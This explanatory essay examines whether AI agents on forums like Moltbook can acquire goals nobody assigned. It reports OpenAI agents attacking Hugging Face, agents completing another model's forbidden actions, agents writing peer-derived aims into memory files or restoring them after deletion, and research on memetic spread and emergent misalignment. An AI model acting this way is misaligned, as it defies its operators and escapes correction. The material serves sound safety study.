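# Can AI agents in online communities acquire goals of their own?

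## What are AI agent communities, and what is the worry about them?

An AI agent community is a set of separately run AI agents that read and answer one another's messages in a shared place. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for agents to post on and people to watch. Communities have also formed in places not meant for them, such as a public wiki in June 2026. The worry is that agents in steady contact could start pursuing goals that no person gave them.

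### Agents and the people behind them

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing which text tends to come next, and uses this to produce new text piece by piece. A chatbot uses a language model to reply and then waits. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model writes out an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next action.

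Every agent has a developer, the company that trained its model, and an operator, the person or organisation that sets it running and gives it its task. On Moltbook these are usually different parties, such as a hobbyist operating an agent whose model comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. In the message-board cases of summer 2026, OpenAI was both. Either party can be the source of an agent's goals, the developer through training and the operator through instructions. An unassigned goal is one that steers an agent's behaviour although neither party specified it.

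Much of the training that turns a model into a capable agent is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not the developer intended it. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an action. Investigators rely heavily on this text to work out what an agent was trying to achieve, although it may not fully explain the action.

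Other agents on a forum can change a model's context, which is all the text the model uses to produce its next output, including its instructions, its recent actions and the posts it has just fetched. Reading the forum does not retrain the model. Contexts are large but finite. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, with context limits of 128,000 to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), depending on the model. When a session filled up, the software replaced the older material with a summary.

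An agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless it saved that information in persistent memory, the files it writes and rereads across sessions. So an aim picked up in conversation lasts only if it gets into a summary or a file. Otherwise, the agent has to pick it up again on each visit.

### OpenClaw

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which explains the lobster jokes and the "Molt" in Moltbook. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine. It can manage files there directly and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). The language model typically runs on its developer's servers. OpenClaw sends the model the context and carries out the actions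 it returns.

Plain text files in a folder define an OpenClaw agent's duties and character. According to OpenClaw's documentation, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions and SOUL.md holds "persona, tone, and boundaries"; both load at every session. MEMORY.md keeps lasting notes, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks for each scheduled waking. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how the software builds the agent's context from such files each time the agent wakes, so the instructions are in place before the model generates any text.

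These files strongly affect agents' behaviour. Wilson and colleagues gave agents with the same model different SOUL.md files. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, one told to explain averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. Changing the model but not the files had a smaller effect, with averages ranging from 92 to 216 words.

The operator can edit the files at any time, and so can the agent if the operator permits it. Wilson and colleagues withheld that permission for SOUL.md because there were already documented cases of agents' personalities drifting after they rewrote the file. An agent's ability to edit its own files is the feature of OpenClaw most directly relevant to the worry about goals, because a line that an agent adds to its SOUL.md after reading a post will shape every later session, including those unrelated to the forum.

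OpenClaw agents also act when nobody has just asked them to, because the software wakes them on a schedule. The default is every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic log-ins. Another version of the OpenClaw documentation describes a "Proactive check" job that also runs every 30 minutes, which the user can change or delete. An agent that posts at four in the morning is therefore following a schedule its operator left on, and the time of the post isn't evidence that the agent has a will of its own.

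### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Huamani reported that Schlicht had wanted his own agent to do more than answer email, and that he and the agent built a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". Schlicht said he had written none of the code himself.

Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) described the sign-up steps in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. A human operator starts by sending the agent a link to a file of instructions on the site. The agent follows them, registers an account and returns a claim link, and the operator posts on X to confirm ownership. Following the same file, the agent also adds an item to its periodic task list, which is to fetch another file from Moltbook and follow whatever is in it if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. (Schlicht spoke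 of agents checking in about every 30 minutes.) Willison pointed out that this arrangement depends on the site's owner never abusing it and nobody breaking in. Whoever controlled that second file could send instructions to all the agents that kept the item on their list, a risk separate from anything agents might do to one another.

The site an agent joins is very like Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes its layout. An agent writes a post in a topic-based community, or "submolt", and other agents vote it up or down and comment on the post or on other comments. An agent can also subscribe to submolts and follow other agents. The feed can rank posts by their votes, so the design partly selects what spreads by showing more agents the posts that other agents approve of.

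It was unclear from the start how many agents Moltbook had and how many of the posts they wrote. In the first week the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, as Huamani reported. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. He could also have posed as any agent on the site, because log-in credentials were exposed until Moltbook fixed the fault.

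Moltbook at first had no way to check that a poster was an agent. In February it began requiring anyone submitting content to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem written in garbled text, within a time limit long enough for a language model but too short for most people. A person can get around this by passing the problem to an AI. A correct answer is therefore decent evidence that a language model was involved at some point, but it does little to rule out that a human chose the words.

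Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that Meta was hiring Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. Meta seems to have been more interested in how the site connected agents than in what they said there. Its statement, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, praised the founders' way of connecting agents "through an always-on directory". *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset of daily activity on the site, shows no detectable break in posting or commenting around the date of the sale.

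The site is still running, but it is much less active. De Marzo and colleagues followed it from its creation to 6 October 2026 and collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. Activity peaked during the launch at about 124,000 active agents a week and has since fallen more than tenfold. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. The remaining agents still produced roughly 10,000 posts a day, so they had a lot of one another's text to read.

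### The worry, in three strengths

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the first to say why a site like Moltbook might matter. In *Import AI 443*, published on 2 February 2026, Clark (2026) called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the mess of the real world, and compared it to a giant scratchpad that all the agents can read from and write to. Clark asked how agents might use it to influence newcomers that arrive as blank slates and to coordinate on a large scale. The essay did not suggest that the agents would form goals.

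By the end of the summer Clark had gone further. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that agents had cooperated in a way that let them "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". In September, with the wiki case also public, Clark wrote more generally in *Import AI 472* that channels between agents can make it easier for AI systems to "develop their own misaligned goals", that is, goals at odds with what people want from them. Clark offered this as an interpretation of the two incidents and did not propose a mechanism. Clark also works for a competitor of OpenAI. The same issue includes the more hopeful point that people can watch a channel once they know agents are using it.

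"Goals of their own" can mean several things, which differ greatly in how alarming they are and what evidence would show them.

The mildest version of the worry is drift, where an agent in a community strays from its operator's task. Suppose someone sends an agent to Moltbook to collect programming tips, and after a week it spends its visits debating the nature of consciousness. It has left its task without necessarily acquiring a new goal. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* noted that Anthropic's Claude, the model behind many Moltbook agents, has a documented tendency to slide into this subject when copies of it talk to each other. Drift is a familiar kind of malfunction, though it can waste the operator's money and do harm if the agent holds passwords.

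Adoption is a stronger claim, that an aim appears in one agent's posts and other agents begin to act on it. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a test for this on Astral Codex Ten in Moltbook's early days, when agents there were founding religions, or pretending to. Suppose one of these religions forbids using tools on the Sabbath. Do its members stop using tools that day in their ordinary work, even if that delays a project for a programmer who sent an agent to Moltbook for fun? Stopping would show that an aim had spread between agents and lasted, while merely posting about the Sabbath would show only that the religion was, so far, a topic of discussion.

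The strongest claim is that a group could pursue an aim that none of its members was given. For example, one agent might gather information, another record it and a third act on it, to serve that aim together. An operator who read only one agent's log might see little besides helpful replies to other agents. This claim relates most directly to fears about losing control of AI systems, since inspecting agents one at a time could miss such an aim. It also requires the strongest evidence, because many agents doing the same thing may simply share a model and a task, and would have done it without communicating.

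### Fad or theatre

In February 2026, many observers saw no cause for worry. Wilson and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theater". The Next Web's *When the machines started talking to each other* attributed the posts to training data and human meddling, and denied that they were evidence of "digital societies beyond human control".

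There were good reasons for this. Platformer found that several of the posts that had frightened people were fake, and some posts about agents wanting to talk in private seem to have been advertising. The genuine posts could have an ordinary explanation. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Huamani that models learn from Reddit threads and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés.

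Mollick's explanation accounts well for how the posts sound, but it explains less about how they affect the agents that read them. Even a speech copied from a science-fiction story could in principle lead the next agent to act. Alexander made a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, which sets aside whether the agents "really" care about what they write and looks at causes and effects, such as whether a complaint about work matches anything real.

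Calling Moltbook a fad has proved fairly accurate for the site itself, where the number of active agents fell tenfold, but less so for agents interacting online more generally. Platformer had expected that the site would not last long and that the same dynamics would return as agents improved. Within five months, agents were leaving each other messages in places unrelated to Moltbook.

The main cases of 2026, in order of date:

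- From 28 January: OpenClaw agents post, vote and comment on Moltbook.
- From February: individual OpenClaw agents act on sites that people use.
- Mid-June: OpenAI agents exchange messages on a public German wiki during a web-lookup task.
- 26 June to 13 July: OpenAI agents share a message board and attack Hugging Face, the period that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined.
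- September, when Clark reported it: 100 agents in a Google DeepMind experiment work on 71 mathematics problems with a shared bulletin board.

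## When does an agent have a goal that nobody gave it?

To show that an agent has a goal nobody gave it, a researcher needs evidence that the agent has the goal and that the goal did not come from its operator or developer. An agent's post about machine freedom, even a stirring one, is weak evidence for either claim.

### What it means to have a goal

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) gave an account of goals that AI researchers still build on. He described predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent, which he called taking the intentional stance. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then expect it to act accordingly. For instance, someone who knows nothing about a chess program can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. On Dennett's view, if the stance reliably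 predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" wants anything.

The obvious objection is that almost anything would qualify. Dennett discussed a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. But everyone already knew that and could only choose the desires to fit it, so Dennett didn't count the prediction in the stance's favour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) describe a similar problem mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. In their framework, a system is an agent with a given utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) if it always adopts a policy with the highest expected score. If the function gives every outcome the same score, every policy is a best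 policy, and every object is an agent. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would change in at least some other circumstances, which excludes the lectern.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer depends on how the observer models the agent. When a mouse heads for the cheese in a maze, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and all three predict the same run. Dennett partly answers this by arguing that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether its predictions come true is an objective matter. Rival descriptions also tend to predict different behavior when something changes. If someone swaps the cheese for bread, a hungry mouse should behave differently from one that only wants cheese.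 An operator can experiment on an AI agent in the same way.

An agent need not be conscious to have a goal of its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that abilities such as modelling other minds can in principle exist without conscious experience. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List ascribes goals to firms and states, and treats consciousness as a separate question that bears on moral status. If an agent keeps copying its operator's files to a public site to advance a cause, the operator has the same problem whether or not the agent is conscious.

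What an agent writes about its wants is poor evidence on its own. For people, Dennett called freely given words the very best evidence of desire. It would be hard to attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy to someone who had never asked for them. A language model, however, can write the same request in any character's voice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that observers of an animal can assume a few basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour, whereas observers of a language model are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A model that only produces text also gives them no separate behaviour to check its words against. Agents are easier to judge in this respect because they also run commands, edit files and spend their operators' money.

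### Where an apparent goal can come from

Suppose an agent on a forum urges other agents to keep the forum online at all costs. At least six things could lie behind the post:

- The operator's instruction: the operator owns the forum and told the agent to campaign for it.
- An instrumental subgoal, which an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal: the agent's task is to collect tips from the forum, and it can't do that if the site closes.
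- A disposition left by training: the training happened to reward keeping conversations going, and closing the forum would end them.
- An aim taken over from another agent: the agent read a similar plea and began to act on it.
- Role-play: the forum reads like science fiction about machines under threat, and the model continued the story with no lasting aim behind the words.
- A human posing as an agent: a person wrote the post.

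The main candidates for unassigned goals are dispositions from training and aims adopted from other agents. A disposition counts as unassigned only if the developer didn't intend it. Such dispositions can arise through goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues an aim that coincided with the intended one in training but is not the same. An adopted aim counts unless the operator told the agent to do whatever other agents ask. If a person posing as an agent writes a plea and a real agent takes it up, the aim came from a human but is still unassigned for that agent.

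Instrumental subgoals are harder to classify. The operator who wanted tips never mentioned keeping the forum open, but that aim depends on the task and should disappear once the task is finished or the same tips turn up elsewhere. It therefore belongs to the assigned goal, even if the agent pursues it by means the operator would have forbidden. If the agent keeps campaigning to keep the forum open after its task is over, the aim has become unassigned. Even a subgoal that serves the assigned goal can be unsafe, because many different tasks can give an agent reason to seek access or resources, a pattern known as instrumental convergence.

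The people responsible for an agent can also want different things. Suppose a customer, who is the user of an airline's booking agent, wants a refund. The airline, its operator, has told it to offer vouchers, and the developer trained the model not to deceive anyone. If the agent admits that the customer is entitled to cash, the airline may feel that its software has developed a will of its own, but the developer gave it the goal of being honest. If the agent instead pays the refund because the customer insisted, it has disobeyed the airline in favour of someone the airline told it to serve. The airline has good reason to care whose wishes the agent follows, but in both cases a person with some standing gave the agent its aim. A stranger on a forum has no such standing unless the operator grants it.

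### Four tests

The useful tests look at what an agent does when circumstances change, and the simplest is whether the aim persists across sessions. An agent begins each session with its trained dispositions, its instructions and its saved files. If an aim returns before the agent has read anything new, it must come from one of these. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which is mainly about cells and tissues, Levin and Resnik make persistence part of the minimum for goal pursuit, along with plasticity, which includes being able to reach a goal from different starting points. They hold that a thermostat meets this minimum and a chunk of granite doesn't. An agent that fails the persistence test may still be dangerous, since it can do a lot of damage in one long session.

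Another test is whether the agent finds new means when something blocks it. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card that covers it, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet. His end is fixed, but his path can vary. James also described a headless frog that wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If an experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left. James took the choice of means as the mark of mind, but the frog suggests that an animal can pass this test with little or no conscious thought. An agent on a forum would pass if a moderator deleted its posts about a cause and it started emailing people about the cause instead of dropping the subject.

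A third sign is that the agent loses something by pursuing the aim. Scott Alexander asked whether agents in a Sabbath-keeping religion would stop using tools that day, which would be a test of this kind. An agent loses almost nothing by posting, but it does worse at its assigned task if it misses a deadline or uses up a limited budget. However, an agent may neglect its task without choosing to, because forum posts have crowded the instructions out of its context. The evidence is stronger if the agent's reasoning mentions the task and the agent still puts the other aim first.

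The aim should also persist when the setting or prompt changes. An investigator can remove the agent's persona, reword its instructions or give it the same opportunity away from the forum. If the agent was only role-playing, the aim should fade. This test also addresses a concern raised in the comments on *grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that a description which predicts behaviour in familiar circumstances may fail in very different ones. One reply was to require the description to predict behaviour in new settings too.

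Passing all four tests is good evidence of a goal, but not proof. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, such as that the observer sees everything relevant and can redesign the agent's surroundings, and that the agent pursues its goal optimally. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so the researchers also looked inside the model for signs of its plans. The tests also can't show where a goal came from. An agent following its operator's instructions would pass all four, so an investigator also has to read those instructions, the agent's files and its logs.

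### Three invented cases

Suppose an agent visits a forum, posts a manifesto calling on machines to overthrow their owners, and then goes back to sorting its user's email. The next day it sorts the email again and doesn't mention the manifesto. The aim hasn't persisted, and the agent hasn't given up anything for it. Nothing has blocked the aim, so we don't know how the agent would respond to an obstacle. If the same agent writes about tomatoes when sent to a gardening forum, role-play is the best explanation. That conclusion would change if the agent began to delay emails from people who had argued against the manifesto.

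In another case, an agent reads a post asking agents to preserve the writings of agents that have gone quiet. It adds a line to its memory file, "Always archive the posts of silent agents", and does so on every later visit. The aim may well survive a change of prompt, because the file loads whatever the prompt says. Even if the agent is only obeying a note, the note is part of the system whose behaviour the operator needs to predict, and neither the operator nor the developer wrote it. The agent therefore has an unassigned goal, which it took from another agent. The operator can test how firmly the agent holds that goal by deleting the line. If the archiving stops, the goal was only a line of text and was easy to remove. If the agent restores the line or saves it under another name, it has found another way to pursue the goal, and the operator has a more serious problem.

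The last agent is supposed to finish a report by noon. Strangers on a forum ask it for help with their code, and it spends the morning helping them, even though it notes in its reasoning that it will miss the deadline, which it does. It clearly sacrificed its assigned task, but its aim in doing so is less clear. Developers train models to be helpful, so the agent may simply be helping whoever asks. The operator could test this by emailing it similar requests from people with unrelated projects. If it drops its work for them too, the cause is a broad disposition and has little to do with the forum. If it abandons its work only for one group's project, it has probably adopted that group's aim. Even the broad disposition goes partly beyond what anyone gave the agent, assuming the developer wanted a helpful model but not one that neglects its operator's work to help strangers.

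### When a group has a goal that its members lack

A group counts as an agent on much the same grounds as an individual. List requires an agent to represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and to be able to act on both. Firms often qualify, because economists explain what they do by treating them as single agents with goals. The pedestrians on a street don't, because treating the crowd as having a purpose doesn't help explain how they move. Cooperation isn't enough either, since List holds that when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) places internet chat groups among those whose members affect how they behave toward one another without doing anything in common. A forum of AI agents would belong there too, unless something turns their separate contributions into joint decisions.

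Voting is one way to do that, and it can commit a group to something its members oppose. In Pettit's example, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
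|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the measure work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the loss bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give up the pay rise? | No | No | No | No |

Each worker answers no to one of the first three questions and therefore opposes the sacrifice. But each of those questions gets two yes votes. If the chair takes a vote on each of them and deduces the answer to the last from the results, the group gives up its pay rise even though all three members opposed doing so. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose are under strong pressure to reason in this way, because a group that contradicts its own earlier judgments can't pursue anything effectively. The problem extends beyond this vote. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss their earlier proof that no procedure satisfying certain minimal conditions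 produces consistent group judgments in every case.

Three agents could stand in for the workers, with a script that counts their votes on each question and acts on what the majority answers imply. An operator who read any one agent's log would find that it opposed the plan, even though the group went ahead. This lends some support to the fear that inspecting agents one at a time could miss a shared aim. But the group's decision follows from considerations its members had agreed on, under a rule that somebody chose, so the group's purposes are far from wholly foreign to its members.

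There is also a case for explaining such decisions through the members alone. Worker A, seeing where the vote is heading, could protect the pay rise by falsely saying that the danger isn't serious, which would change the majority on that question to no. Anyone who treated the group as a single mind would think it had changed its opinion about electrocution and miss the real reason. The group-level description is useful only where it predicts well.

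Jørgensen and colleagues tested how well they could predict a country's behavior by treating it as one agent. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, voting on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels. When the median vote decided, the predictions had 88.6% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. The error was 95.0% lower than the baseline's under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a more elaborate rule that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as one agent did 9.3% worse than the baseline. So whether it made sense to call a country an agent depended heavily on how it combined its citizens' votes.

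The same paper analyses a pair of programs common in reinforcement learning. A critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither has the reward as its objective, but the researchers proved that the pair can be modelled as a single agent that maximises it. Engineers build the pair for that purpose, so they gave it this goal. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, a group is at most a trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever happens in the rest of the system. An investigator can test for this in an agent community by cutting the agents off from one another and checking whether their behaviour changes. If a hundred copies of one model search for the same answer whether or not they share a message board, the board hasn't given them a collective goal.

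## How could a goal arise or spread among agents that read each other's posts?

An aim can pass from one agent to another through reading and writing, without anyone retraining a model. It is harder to explain how a community could produce an aim that none of its members started with. Five routes could contribute, and they can work together. We can return to the example of the forum post where agents are asked to archive the writings of agents that have stopped posting.

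### A post enters another agent's context

When another agent fetches the post, the text enters the same context as the operator's instructions. Developers train models to follow the operator over text from elsewhere, but this is a learned tendency, and the software does not separate the two. The agent may treat "archive the silent agents" as a topic to discuss or an instruction to follow.

A post can also work as an example. Language models readily infer a task from a few demonstrations. If six agents in a thread report that they have archived a friend's posts, a seventh report is the most likely continuation, and an agent with tools may well archive something too, even if nobody asks it to.

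Agents adopt an aim in this way much more easily than they invent one, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). An agent that would rarely think up a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that its context presents as work already under way. In the main comparison, four models took a forbidden action in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they resumed another model's half-finished violation. The researchers suggest several reasons. The agent may assume that someone has already approved the plan, or it may just complete the obvious next step. It may trust a bad plan because accurate observations accompany it. It may also be more likely to act on a fully written-out command than on a description of the same act. The experiments don't show which of these matters most.

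### The agent saves the aim in memory

A goal lasts longer if the agent writes it down, and the choice of file matters a lot. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. Their agents had a SOUL.md file that loaded each time they woke, as in OpenClaw. Agents that had saved the idea there passed it on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. When agents in the second group didn't pass the idea on, it was usually because they never brought it up.

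Memory may also preserve some aims more than others. An agent that has come to want better treatment for AI systems has a reason to leave notes about it, because later sessions could carry on the work, while an agent that only wants to finish a report by noon has no such reason. Notes about long-term aims could therefore pile up even if very few sessions produce them. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes this argument about memory that many copies of a model share across a company. It adds that testing before release could miss the problem, since testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated notes. Redwood called the risk speculative at the time because it lacked clear examples.

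### Votes and ranking select what agents copy

If posts vary, and agents copy some more than others, a forum will fill up with the kinds of posts that get copied most. Posts vary because agents put ideas in their own words, and a feed ranked by votes gives popular posts more readers. This can happen without anyone checking whether a post is useful to an operator. A fix for a calendar bug helps a few agents once, whereas any agent can reply to a moving appeal on behalf of those who are silent. If the appeal gets more votes, later posts will build on it.

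Votes might also change the agents that receive them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts of agents on Moltbook with the agents' descriptions of themselves. Of 9,214 agents with enough material, 71% strayed further from their descriptions after their most upvoted post than before it. This is consistent with agents following the crowd, but Moltbook agents generally drifted from their descriptions during their first week, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the votes. Votes can influence an agent only if the agent reads its score or the votes change what appears in its feed.

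Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that this selection would favour ambitious aims. An agent with an ambitious aim needs help, Anderson reasons, and so has more reason to recruit. When an operator clears away a group of agents, the groups that re-form will also tend to be the persistent ones. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues give some reason for doubt. As their agents reworded an ideology, it often became more agreeable. A campaign for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as real, and a doctrine of American dominance turned into a remark about depending on Linux computers. The diluted messages spread just as well as the originals. An aim has to appeal to its readers as well as motivate its promoters, and these requirements can conflict. Anderson also concedes that the agents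 in the Hugging Face attack stuck to an unambitious goal.

### Copies of one model push each other further

Agents that run on the same model share its habits and blind spots, so they tend to find each other's posts agreeable, and a small shared leaning can grow. Suppose an agent writing alone devotes 1% of its sentences to the rights of machines. When it reads other agents' posts, it adds to that 1% nine-tenths of the share it finds in them. The forum will settle at 10%, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If agents add only half of the share they read, it will settle at 2%. Someone who tested a single agent alone would see 1% in both cases and could not tell the two forums apart.

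Conformity can have a similar effect on opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of agents that settled on positions their members rejected when questioned alone. A minority could change the group's position by posting far more than its share, and the other members then kept one another at the new position after the minority had stopped.

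Copies of the same model can also start behaving badly without communicating. Anderson points out that if some feature of a shared environment triggers bad behaviour in one copy, it will probably do so in many. A mixture of models should reduce this risk, but only partly, because different models can still respond alike. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked various models to write self-spreading messages, nearly all of them wrote about resonance, persistence and consciousness.

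### Posts and behaviour enter later training

None of these changes alters the model itself, but training on the agents' posts could make them permanent. The posts are easy to obtain. Feng and colleagues assembled their dataset of a million Moltbook posts from ten public collections, which anyone building a model could also download.

Text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them. A forum full of talk about rebellion could therefore make future models slightly more rebellious,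 if enough of that talk got through the developers' filters.

Filters that look for alarming content might not be enough to stop a goal from spreading. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from training data that never mentions them. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers collected self-descriptions from a version of GPT-4.1 that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. Training the original model on those descriptions made it misbehave too, mainly in tasks where it acted as an agent. Training it on its own self-descriptions had no such effect.

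Behaviour can also enter training more directly. If agents meet on a message board during reinforcement learning, and those that use it score higher, training will strengthen the habit of looking for message boards. Anderson notes that some OpenAI models encountered the Hugging Face group during training, but doesn't expect a large effect unless such incidents recur. This route is slower than the others and much harder to reverse. Every agent that runs on the model would have the trained disposition, including those that have never visited a forum, and an operator couldn't remove it by deleting a line from a file.

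### A toy model of spread

A simple calculation shows why small changes in these conditions can matter so much. Let c be the number of agents that read an adopter's posts each day, p the chance that a reader adopts the aim, and d the number of days an adopter keeps promoting it. The number of new adopters per adopter is then

R = c × p × d

Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number, for diseases. Below 1, each round of adopters is smaller than the last and the aim dies out. Above 1, the aim tends to spread, although it may still die out by chance early on. All the figures in this table are invented.

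| Situation | c | p | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents soon forget the aim | 20 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Agents save the aim in memory | 20 | 0.01 | 30 | 6 |
| Agents save it but are ten times as wary | 20 | 0.001 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Agents soon forget it, but all run a susceptible model | 20 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |

When R is 0.6, one agent's idea reaches an average of 2.5 agents, including the first (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on). When R is 6, the first three rounds add 6, 36 and 216 adopters. The only difference between the first two rows is that agents remember the post for longer in the second. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold differently, saying that an idea spreads if each adopter meets more than 1/p other agents. In the first row, 1/p is 100, but an adopter reaches only 60 agents in three days.

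Wariness can cancel out the effect of memory, and it may take little effort to produce. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made the agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study almost immune to them. The last row illustrates the danger of correlated models. Suppose a post persuades a tenth of the agents running one particular model and none of the agents running other models. On a mixed forum where a tenth of the agents run that model, the average p is 0.01 and the aim dies out. On a forum where every agent runs it, the aim keeps spreading, even without lasting memory.

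The formula treats p as fixed, but *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found an S-shaped pattern, in which social pressure has little effect at first and then a lot. Beliefs in these experiments were also harder to dislodge than to prevent, so pushing R back below 1 might not make agents drop an aim they had already adopted. The formula also leaves out the limited supply of agents that haven't yet adopted the aim, and moderators, who can cut c by hiding posts or d by suspending agents. Finally, it averages over adopters that differ greatly in how many others they convert. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimated that early adopters in its simulations each converted 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but a few agents could have done most of the spreading.

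Adoption is the hardest thing to measure. Many agents may read a post and do nothing. In Feng and colleagues' data, 65.6% of posts on Moltbook received no comments. Other agents may repeat a slogan without acting on it, so a count of posts could put R well above 1 when only the words are spreading. The real R for a site like Moltbook may be low. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of the site and looked for messages that would keep spreading through its posts, but found none. The agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

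### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much broader claim that no society of agents can keep improving itself while remaining both cut off from the outside world and as safe as it was at the start.

Their model begins with a standard, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it would have if the agents were ideally safe. Almost all of that probability falls on a set of safe texts. In each round, the agents together produce N texts, perhaps after some filtering of their own, and then every agent retrains on those texts and nothing else. The society is isolated in the sense that, given the agents' present state, their next state doesn't depend on π*. In other words, nobody outside corrects them. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of safety by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the standard and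 P, the distribution of texts the agents train on in a given round:

D(π* ‖ P) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P(z)]

The sum runs over all texts z. It is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the agents rarely produce texts that are likely under the standard.

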